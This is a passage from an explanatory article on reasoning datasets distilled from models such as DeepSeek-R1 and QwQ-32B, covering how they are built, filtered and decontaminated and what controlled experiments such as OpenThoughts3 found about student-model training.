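# Reasoning datasets distilled from stronger AI models: what they teach and how they differ from general instruction data

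## What a distilled reasoning dataset contains

A distilled reasoning dataset is a collection of questions, each with a step-by-step solution written by a strong language model, called the teacher. Developers use the dataset to train another model, called the student and usually smaller, to work through problems in the same way. This procedure is called distillation. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) traces the current wave of these datasets to the release of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which let users read and collect the long reasoning that came before an answer.

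A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. A base model has learned this from a very large body of ordinary text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a much smaller set of requests with responses worth imitating. Some students start as base models, while others, including the one in most of Guha and colleagues' experiments, could already follow instructions before they were trained on any reasoning data.

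### One question, three records

Take the question: how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both? A dataset can pair it with the bare answer, 40. It can pair it with a short worked solution: there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, the 6 multiples of 15 sit in both counts and must leave both, and 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40. Or it can include a long reasoning trace, the text a teacher writes before it commits to an answer:

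> Okay, so I need the numbers below 100 that 3 or 5 divides. Multiples of 3: 99 is the last, so 33. Multiples of 5: 95 is the last, so 19. The overlap is 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, that's 6. So 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, the question has "but not both". 46 still includes the multiples of 15, once each. They have to go completely, so 46 − 6 = 40. Let me try it below 16: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12. That's 6, and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Good.

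Real traces often run to thousands of tokens, but they have the same parts: a wrong turn, a correction and a check. After the trace, the teacher normally writes a clean solution, so the full record has a question, a trace and an answer. Researchers can therefore make answer-only data by deleting the trace. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) did this for one of its experiments, and if the remaining text had an answer in brackets, it kept only the first bracketed answer.

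Short worked solutions more often come from a different model than the long ones. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and long ones from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same family and size. That similarity makes the comparison fairer, but the model still changes along with the length.

### A reasoning record beside a general instruction record

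General instruction data pairs many kinds of requests with finished responses and leaves out the reasoning that led to them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, allows an unusually direct comparison because the same team built both a reasoning set and a general one. The reasoning set has 2.27 million records and the general set has 2.15 million. Mathematics, science and code make up about 72% of the reasoning records and about a third of the general ones. The rest of the general set covers chat, safety, many languages, logic puzzles and software tool calls (about 228,000 examples).

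So the two sets overlap in subject. The reasoning set includes nearly 450,000 chat and instruction-following requests with traces attached, and the general set includes 99,268 science questions taken from reasoning data with the traces removed. Other reasoning sets are narrower. OpenThoughts3, built by Guha and colleagues, contains only mathematics (850,000 records), code (250,000) and science (100,000).

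The most obvious difference is length. Olmo 3's reasoning set has 45.4 billion tokens, about thirteen times as many as its general set, which has 3.4 billion tokens in nearly as many records. Both totals include the prompts, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later model in the series. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) reports that records in OpenR1-Math-220k, a widely used mathematics set, average 5,626 tokens, with the middle half between 2,764 and 7,653. A companion to Olmo 3's general set contains a preferred and a rejected response to each request. By comparison, its preferred chat responses average 383 tokens, according to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026).

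A trace's length depends on the teacher model as well as the question. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), one teacher's correct responses to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, averaged 1,689 tokens, while another's averaged 633.

Most reasoning questions also have answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its mathematics questions as verifiable by fixed rules or against a known answer, while its general requests include creative writing and role-play, which have no such answer. This distinction has exceptions too, since a program can check whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs. Olmo 3's builders used such checks to filter instruction-following records.

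A trace reads like someone thinking aloud. A mathematics record in *DeepSeek-R1* has "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" near the start and "Wait, that seems too simplified" further on. The solution after the trace starts over in textbook prose. Even a request for a short comic poem has a trace in which the model plans the twist. This tone is not necessarily a sign of real deliberation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) warns that data curation and fine-tuning may have shaped these human-like patterns. A teacher model can also produce the tone on request. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave a teacher each question with its correct answer, asked for a concise summary of the steps, and told it to begin with "Okay".

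A pair of tags usually marks the start and end of the reasoning trace, separating it from the answer. The student model has to learn these tags like any other text, and if it never writes the closing tag, it doesn't get to an answer.

### What the training rewards

Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_N for the tokens of the response. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible, on average over the dataset:

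loss = Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, define the training loss as a sum of each token's surprisal, the negative log of the probability the student gave it. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss excludes the question. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* counts only the assistant's text and the token that ends its turn, as is usual.

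So the loss rewards copying the trace one token at a time, and no term in it scores the answer separately. In the trace above, training raises the probability of the mistaken 46 where the teacher wrote it, just as it raises the probability of 40 a few lines later. A student model that would otherwise count by blocks of 15, which also works, gets no credit for doing so. The loss can also be computed on a trace that has no answer. Training runs limit the length of each trace, typically to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), and a longer trace may lose its end, including the answer. Some dataset builders drop such records instead.

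The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the teacher, so during this training the student never has to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation tries to address this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models after pretraining, concludes that imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, and that the student can at best equal its demonstrator. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a dataset builder can discard the teacher's failures before training the student.

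Because the loss is summed over tokens, longer responses count for more in a mixture. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 instruction responses of 200 tokens each and 1,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each. The traces are half of the records but about 98% of the tokens the student trains on (8,000,000 of 8,200,000). Matching the token counts would take 40 instruction responses per trace.

In actual mixtures, too, reasoning data makes up a larger share of the tokens than of the samples. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of 3.5 million reasoning samples and 1.6 million others, with the reasoning samples about five times as long. By those figures, reasoning data makes up 69% of the samples and roughly 92% of the tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) avoids this mismatch by setting its proportions in tokens that enter the loss.

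A token share is only a rough guide to influence on training. Some training code averages the loss within each record before combining records, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that much of a trace is routine, such as the digits of a simple sum, and adds little to the loss, while a small group of high-loss tokens supplies most of the training signal. The 98% figure therefore probably overstates how far the traces outweigh the rest, by an amount that depends on the data.

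### How the studies keep score

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitation. The model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike imitation, this method rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it.

The usual measure for any training method is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right in one attempt. Because a single attempt is noisy, researchers often average over many attempts, and some papers call the result avg@k. Pass@k, by contrast, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 therefore means that the model can solve many of the problems but rarely does so in a single attempt.

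Five tests recur in the literature.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 problems a year from a hard American school mathematics contest | The final whole number must match |
| MATH500 | 500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME | The final answer must match |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, dated so that testers can pick recent ones | The program must pass test cases |
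| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | The chosen option must match; guessing earns 25% |
| IFEval | Requests with explicit constraints on form, such as a word limit | A program checks each constraint |

Unlike the other four benchmarks, IFEval requires little reasoning. It is included to test whether training on traces has made the student model worse at following instructions. *Olmo 3* removed the trace before scoring on all five benchmarks, so the scores depend entirely on the final answer, which accounts for fewer training tokens than the trace.

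Small differences in benchmark scores may be noise. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score of a single run by 3.3 points, which is why *Olmo 3* averages 32 attempts per problem. It reports a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.9 on IFEval across repeated runs of the same models. Most of the students in these studies are small open models, far weaker than the best current systems, so their scores are useful for comparing datasets but are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

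### What the student might be learning

Researchers agree on nearly all of this but disagree about what the student learns from the data. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* expresses a common view, that traces let a smaller model acquire strong reasoning ability. If the ability is new, the student should solve problems that it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts, so pass@k should rise even when k is large. Correctness should also matter a good deal, since the student would learn mathematical errors in the traces. More varied problems should keep helping, and the gains should be largest in the subject of the training data.

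Yu and colleagues argue more modestly that the student mainly learns to organise knowledge it already had into sustained, step-by-step work, though they do not rule out that it also gains some knowledge. On this account, the base model could already check a result or abandon a bad approach but rarely did. If they are right, distillation should raise pass@1 but barely change pass@k at large k. A small dataset might be enough, and practice on mathematics should carry over to code and science. Training on traces with wrong final answers should work almost as well as training on correct ones, provided the traces show the right habits. Researchers should also be able to find the relevant mechanisms by measuring the base model's internals before any distillation.

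Alternatively, the student may copy only the format of the traces, such as their length and their use of "Okay" and "Wait". In that case, scrambling the logic of the training traces while keeping their surface should barely reduce the student's accuracy. Altering a step in the student's own trace should usually leave its answer unchanged. The student should also be no more accurate than one trained on the same questions without the traces.

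If wrong traces teach nearly as well as right ones, that is evidence against a new ability, but it fits both of the other accounts. Scrambled traces distinguish those two better, because scrambling should make it harder to learn when to check one's work but barely affect how well a format is copied. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a test with four options, blind guessing gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so a high pass@k on GPQA-Diamond is not evidence of hidden ability. Lucky success is much less likely on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. Different accounts may also fit different students, since a habit that one base model shows occasionally may be missing from a smaller one.

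## How the datasets are made, according to their published records

Most public knowledge about how developers build reasoning datasets comes from the papers and release notes published with them. These records are good evidence of what a team did but weak evidence that any particular step was necessary. A team usually trains a model on the finished dataset and reports its scores, but a good score could come from the questions, the teacher model, the filtering or the student model's ability before training. The OpenThoughts project, for instance, verified most answers in its first dataset but dropped verification from its third after its experiments showed no clear benefit.

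### From short rationales to long traces

Teacher-written reasoning is older than the current reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answer questions step by step. They kept the responses with correct final answers and fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on them. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems with several steps, the largest student got 33% right after fine-tuning, compared with 5% when it was only prompted to reason. Sampling 64 teacher solutions per question raised its score to 53%. On GSM8K, which is harder, the student got about 7% and the teacher only 40%. The main parts of the current method (prompting, filtering by answer and repeated sampling) were therefore in place by 2022, but the teachers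 were weak and their solutions were short.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used rationales differently. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write a label and a short justification for each example. The student then learned two separate tasks, and a prefix on the input told it which one to do:

loss = loss on the label + λ × loss on the rationale

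Here λ sets the weight of the second task. When answering, the student gave only the label. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained this way on an eighth of the data beat one trained by ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The student wrote out no reasoning before answering, so extra reasoning at that stage can't explain its gain, as it could for students trained on long traces.

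Meanwhile, ChatGPT had made another kind of imitation popular, in which developers trained small open models on its finished responses to all sorts of requests. Some reported near parity with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with student models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the student models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. For example, one student model's answer to a question about a reinforcement learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong.

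This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The students trained on at most 150 million tokens, and the responses were finished answers without long reasoning traces. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained a student on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about Wikipedia-style facts, it improved a lot on that task. They also found that a larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. The successful students of 2025 are consistent with this, since they started from much stronger base models than the LLaMA models available in 2023.

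With Orca, also from 2023, Microsoft tried to fix the problem by changing the data. Its developers argued that earlier students had copied style because short responses gave them little reasoning to copy. They therefore prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step and trained a 13-billion-parameter student on millions of these explanations. The explanations were still tidy accounts for a reader, without the dead ends and corrections of a long trace.

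### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Bespoke Labs' *Launching the Open Thoughts Project*, published the same month, the release made it possible to produce reasoning demonstrations cheaply and in large numbers.

The traces came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and that its responses became much longer. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its reflections early in training and became common after about 8,000 steps. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek kept correct ones, had another model rewrite them, and used the result to start training R1.

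After a round of reinforcement learning on that model, they sampled the reasoning data for the next stage. Strictly speaking, then, the teacher was an intermediate version of R1 and not the finished model. The developers drew several responses per question, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They then added general data. The paper gives these counts and average lengths, from which the shares follow:

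| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

This dataset is usually described as 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, but the split by subject is about 627,000 and 178,000. The difference may be due to software engineering tasks such as program repair, which the developers collected with the general data but could have counted as code.

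Many of the general examples have traces too. For some tasks, the developers prompted DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, to write out its thinking before answering. They left the trace out for greetings such as "hello". They asked for short paragraphs and a natural, conversational tone, so the traces sound human partly by design.

Creating the data was cheap compared with training the teacher. DeepSeek puts it at 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero, the data and R1 together. (That total leaves out the base model.)

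DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model built on the same base. All of the training after that base differs between the two models, so the gap can't be attributed to the reasoning traces alone, but it is far too large to be noise.

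*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training after pretraining, calls this the most clearly documented recipe for a reasoning model and notes that the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed it. DeepSeek published the recipe and the student models but not the dataset, and several groups set out to build an open version of the dataset.

### Collecting the questions

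A collaboration of universities and the company Bespoke Labs released OpenThoughts-114K, one of the first of these datasets, on 28 January 2025. The group collected questions, had R1 answer them, checked the answers, and mixed the subjects. The dataset has about 89,000 questions in mathematics, 20,000 in code, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles.

Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes a dataset that began with 173,000 questions from existing collections, including three sets of programming problems (TACO, APPS and CodeContests). Other builders have models write the questions. Guha and colleagues distinguish between questions that a model invents more or less from scratch and questions that it derives from existing text, such as an organic chemistry textbook. When they compared 62 question sources across three subjects, neither kind was consistently better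 than questions written by people.

The collections overlap a good deal. Muennighoff and colleagues began their dataset, s1K, with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from the mathematics collection NuminaMATH. They also added 182 problems from Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in interviews. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, drew on past AIME problems and a version of NuminaMATH, so results from the two datasets are less independent than they look.

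### Removing test questions

Competition problems circulate widely, so any large collection is likely to include some that also appear in benchmarks. A student model that has trained on a test question may simply recall the answer. Guha and colleagues describe two checks for this overlap, in the form they chose for the later OpenThoughts3 pipeline.

The first compares each training question with each test question, character by character:

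similarity = 100 × L / max(|a|, |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts, and L is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 75 counts as a leak. The second check splits both texts into tokens and looks for a shared run of 13 tokens. If either check finds a match, the question is removed from the dataset.

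Each check can catch copies that the other misses. If a 150-character introduction is added to a 300-character test question, the similarity is at best about 100 × 300 / 450 = 67, so the first check misses the copy, but the second detects the unchanged run of tokens. Replacing every tenth word with a synonym may leave no run of 13 matching tokens for the second check to detect, but most of the characters remain in order, so the first check can still catch the copy.

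To set the thresholds, the team assembled 3,092 leaked questions, some exact and some altered, and 3,000 clean ones. The final version of the checks missed 12 of the leaked questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. This result is impressive but probably optimistic, because the team tuned the checks on these same questions and chose the alterations itself (extra context, substituted words and changed formatting). A thorough rewrite or a translation could get past both checks.

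Other teams use shorter runs, which catch more leaks but also discard more questions that aren't leaks. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for shared runs of eight words or word pieces, and DeepSeek looked for runs of ten. DeepSeek also took its mathematics training questions only from competitions held before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this kind of matching can't catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may have leaked.

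DeepSeek could also apply the filter to its pretraining data, where it removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The builder of an open dataset can't do this. If a student model starts from Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5's pretraining text included a benchmark, cleaning the traces won't undo that exposure. Scores on contests held after the base model's release are therefore better evidence.

These checks also don't remove questions that are merely similar to the test questions, and they aren't meant to. The s1K pool includes AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and AIME 2024 was one of its three main tests. Training on past exam problems is legitimate, but it means the score measures performance on a familiar kind of problem.

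### Choosing hard questions

Many builders try to remove easy questions, because a student model learns little from questions it can already answer. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this filtering in unusual detail. They started with 59,029 questions, dropped those for which the request to the teacher failed, leaving 54,116, and then dropped those with formatting faults, leaving 51,581. They then had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt every remaining question and removed any that either model solved, which left 24,496.

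For the final 1,000 questions, they first selected 384 from sources they trusted. They filled each remaining place by choosing a field of mathematics or science at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with longer traces. The final set covers 50 fields. They favoured longer traces because they assumed harder problems need more thinking. This is plausible when all the traces come from one teacher, but a trace can also be long because the teacher repeats itself.

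Ye and colleagues filtered even more heavily. They started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept problems on which much stronger models, including R1, also had low success rates. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems.

Guha and colleagues used cheaper proxies for question difficulty when building OpenThoughts3. For code, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate how hard each question was. For mathematics and science, they had a similar model answer the questions and kept the questions with the longest answers.

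### Sampling and checking the teacher's work

The teacher then answers each question once or several times. OpenThoughts-114K appears from the counts to have one response per question, while DeepSeek sampled several and the OpenThoughts3 pipeline used 16. The number of records in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its variety. At 16 responses each, OpenThoughts3's 1.2 million records would come from about 75,000 questions, fewer than in OpenThoughts-114K.

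Repeated sampling also changes which questions enter the dataset. Suppose the teacher solves one question 90% of the time and another 30%. With a single attempt, the harder question has a 30% chance of being included. With four attempts, its chance rises to 76%, since 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. But if the builder keeps every correct response, the easier question contributes 3.6 traces on average and the harder one only 1.2. Repeated sampling therefore adds more hard questions but still tilts the dataset towards easy ones, unless the builder limits the number of traces per question.

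For OpenThoughts-114K, the team checked code by running it against existing test cases. For math problems, a language model compared R1's solution with a reference solution. The team also verified the puzzles, but not the science questions. About a third of the records failed verification, which cut the dataset from 173,000 records to 114,000.

That third doesn't precisely measure how often R1 was wrong. When Guha and colleagues used Math-Verify, a stricter program that extracts the final answer and compares it by rule, only 83,000 records passed. A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer written in unexpected notation, while a model used as a judge can accept a wrong one. Bespoke Labs preferred the judge because it kept more data and led to better student models.

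Checking code requires test cases, which contest sites don't always publish. For 7,655 problems from two such sites, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate candidate tests. It discarded any test that known correct submissions failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect ones. This takes more work than checking a numerical answer, and a program that passes the chosen tests could still be wrong.

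None of these methods checks the reasoning itself. Ho and colleagues pointed this out in 2022, particularly for multiple-choice questions, where a model can easily choose the right option through bad reasoning. A trace can also be sound for thousands of tokens and still end in a wrong answer because of an error in the final sum.

Verification also conflicts with difficulty filtering because it removes questions the teacher gets wrong, and many of those are the hard questions that difficulty filtering is meant to keep. Muennighoff and colleagues resolved this by keeping wrong answers in s1K, since they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the responses to be correct. The s1K record doesn't show whether keeping the wrong answers was the right choice.

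### Formatting and mixing

The builder then puts the records into a fixed format, with tags around the trace. For OpenThoughts-114K, the team stores R1's reasoning and its final solution in separate fields, along with the question, the reference solution, the subject, the source and any test cases. The team also released the unverified 173,000 records, so anyone can test the value of verification by training on both versions.

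The last step is to decide how much general instruction data to include, if any. The right amount depends on the student model. OpenThoughts-114K has none. Its students started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which could already hold a conversation and follow instructions. Five of DeepSeek's six students started from base models (two of them specialised in mathematics), so they had to learn these skills from the general data, which made up a fifth of the dataset.

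### The main datasets

Most of the well-known open reasoning datasets date from the first half of 2025. According to the release log of Open Thoughts (2025), Bespoke-Stratos-17k came out on 22 January, a dataset almost seven times as large followed six days later, and one with a million records came out on 3 April. The last two rows of the table below are general instruction mixtures, included for comparison.

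| Dataset | Released | Size and subjects | Source of the responses | Check on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's training data (closed) | January 2025 | 804,745; three quarters mathematics and code | Intermediate version of R1; DeepSeek-V3 for some general data | Rules, tests and a model judge; only correct reasoning responses kept |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | January 2025 | 17,000; mathematics, code, science, puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o-mini filtered out wrong solutions |
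| OpenThoughts-114K | January 2025 | 114,000; mostly mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | Tests for code, a model judge for mathematics, none for science |
| s1K | January 2025 | 1,000; mostly mathematics, some science | Gemini Flash Thinking | Graded, but wrong answers kept |
| LIMO | February 2025 | 817; mathematics | Official solutions where available, plus others | Selection by hand |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | February 2025 | 220,000; mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | Verified against known answers |
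| OpenThoughts2-1M | April 2025 | 1 million; mostly mathematics and code | DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed: about 200,000 of the added records are unverified |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | June 2025 | 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code, 100,000 science | QwQ-32B | None |
| Olmo 3 reasoning set | November 2025 | 2.27 million; about 72% mathematics, science and code | Several models | Varies by subject; programs check instruction-following records |
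| ShareGPT-Mix (general) | 2023 | 50,000 shared conversations, 27,000 answers to set questions, 10,000 exchanges from Discord | ChatGPT | None |
| Olmo 3 general set | November 2025 | 2.15 million; about a third mathematics, science and code, the rest chat, safety, languages, logic puzzles and tool calls | Several models | Varies by subject |

Some of the datasets build on earlier ones. OpenThoughts-114K extends Bespoke-Stratos-17k, and OpenThoughts2-1M contains OpenThoughts-114K along with many records from the OpenR1 project. A student model trained on the newest of these three therefore gets much of the same data as students trained on the earlier two. NVIDIA worked on a larger scale, and Guha and colleagues list 3.9 million training examples for its Nemotron Nano model. That model also went through reinforcement learning, so its scores don't measure the effect of the traces alone.

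Of the two general mixtures, ShareGPT-Mix consists mostly of conversations, some with many turns, that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. The newer Olmo 3 set is a planned mixture, so "general instruction data" in a 2026 comparison can include far more technical material than it did in 2023.

Work on open datasets has since moved towards agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. Open Thoughts is now building OpenThoughts-Agent, a collection of training data for agents. Judging by their names, the 32-billion-parameter models it has released were trained on sets of between 316 and 10,000 examples, far smaller than OpenThoughts3. A record of an agent's work also has to include the tools' results, which the student model must read but shouldn't learn to make up.

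Open Thoughts lists the permissive Apache-2.0 licence for its code repository, and DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. But a dataset's licence covers only what its publisher is entitled to grant. If the traces came from a commercial service, the provider's terms of use also matter, and the rights in the original questions may matter too.

### Who can supply traces

Most of the traces in the open datasets above came from R1 and QwQ-32B. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run their parameters, so users see everything they write, including the trace. The traces in s1K came instead from a commercial Google model, whose service at the time returned the reasoning along with the answer. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that companies offering reasoning models now typically hide the full trace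 from users, and that unauthorised distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use.

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that argues for countermeasures, collects the main claims. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning. A White House memorandum of 23 April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American systems on an industrial scale. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the government to act, and officials had threatened sanctions. OpenAI said it used machine learning and human reviewers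 to detect such activity. The usage figures are the companies' own, and Anthropic's total covers many kinds of exchanges, not just reasoning traces.

As a result, most open studies of long traces use R1, QwQ-32B or a closely related model as the teacher, and some of their findings may be specific to how those models write.

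## Controlled experiments on how to build a dataset

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one choice about how to build the dataset, keep the rest fixed and train the same student model again, which shows how much that choice matters. Guha and colleagues report in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that they ran more than 1,000 such experiments to develop OpenThoughts3.

### The OpenThoughts3 experiments

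In each experiment, Guha and colleagues trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 records and scored it on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They usually kept the option with the best average before moving on to the next choice. They worked on one subject at a time, so every average below comes from a student trained on one subject and tested on all three. Most standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

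| Choice | Training subject | Option chosen | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sources | Code | Best two: 41.3 | Best sixteen: 36.4 |
| Answers per question | Science | Sixteen: 36.2 | One: 35.0 |
| Answer filter | Mathematics | None (random half of the answers): 41.6 | Only answers that a GPT model accepted: 40.0 |
| Teacher | Code | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 42.3 |
| Teacher | Mathematics | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 41.6 |

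The choice of questions made a very large difference. Before training, the student averaged about 31 on these tests, based on the scores the paper lists. With R1 answering every question, the best code source raised the average to 38.8 and the worst lowered it to 21.6. Training on thousands of traces from a strong teacher can therefore make a student worse. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because the team repeated the questions from small sources until they had 31,600.

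Combining more than two sources didn't help. The average for code fell from 41.3 with two sources to 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen, and mathematics and science showed a similar pattern. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. But each added source ranked below the ones already in the mix, so quality fell as diversity rose, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of diversity. (Yu and colleagues tested the diversity of prompts separately.)

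Filtering for difficult questions helped. Selecting questions by GPT-4o-mini's difficulty ratings raised code scores by about 6 points over random selection, and selecting by answer length raised mathematics scores by about 4. Both methods worked better than older filters that use simple text classifiers or measure how similar a question is to chosen examples.

With the total fixed at 31,600 records, sixteen answers per question leaves room for only 1,975 questions. Surprisingly, students trained this way did about as well as students trained on many more questions with one answer each. In science, nine combinations of repeated answers and duplicate removal all scored between 34.2 and 36.2. In mathematics, four answers per question scored higher than sixteen, but the team chose sixteen because it produces more records from a limited supply of questions.

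To test answer filters, the team collected 63,200 answers, applied a filter and drew 31,600 from what remained. No filter for mathematics beat a random draw. Removing the answers that a GPT model judged wrong lowered the average on the mathematics tests from 64.8 to 61.4. Some filters ranked first for code and science, but their lead was too small to justify discarding answers. Keeping all 63,200 mathematics answers gave the highest overall average, 41.9, though that student model trained on twice as much data as the others.

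An earlier comparison suggests that the value of verification depends on the student's size. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 when trained on OpenThoughts-114K, most of which the team had verified, and 45.0 when trained on the unverified version. A 32-billion-parameter student did better with the verified data, averaging 64.5 against 62.1. The unverified version has about 50% more records, which could explain the smaller student's result but not the larger one's. The team also compared two sets of 16,000 code records. Training on records that had passed model-written tests gave a slightly lower LiveCodeBench score than training on a random sample (36.0 against 38.5).

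Benchmark scores can also depend on which program extracts the student's answers. One 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.0 on MATH500 with one program and 82.2 with another, a far larger gap than most of the score differences between datasets.

The last choice was the teacher. QwQ-32B's traces produced better students than R1's, although R1 scores 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA-Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance questions. With mathematics traces, the student trained on QwQ-32B's was better at mathematics and science than the one trained on R1's, but worse at code (10.9 against 14.9).

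The finished dataset applies these choices on a larger scale. The team kept the proportions of mathematics, code and science from OpenThoughts2 and didn't test alternatives. Training the same student on all 1.2 million records produced OpenThinker3-7B. The table compares OpenThinker3-7B with its starting model and with the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

| Test | Before training | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student |
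|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 |

The team didn't use AIME 2025 or the newer LiveCodeBench problems while choosing the recipe, so the gains on them can't come from tuning to the test. They also held back Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and found that more data didn't raise the student's score on it. This would make sense if the traces teach ways of working but few new facts. However, the scores are so low that the student may be mostly guessing, and a test this hard could miss a modest improvement.

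### Whether a thousand examples are enough

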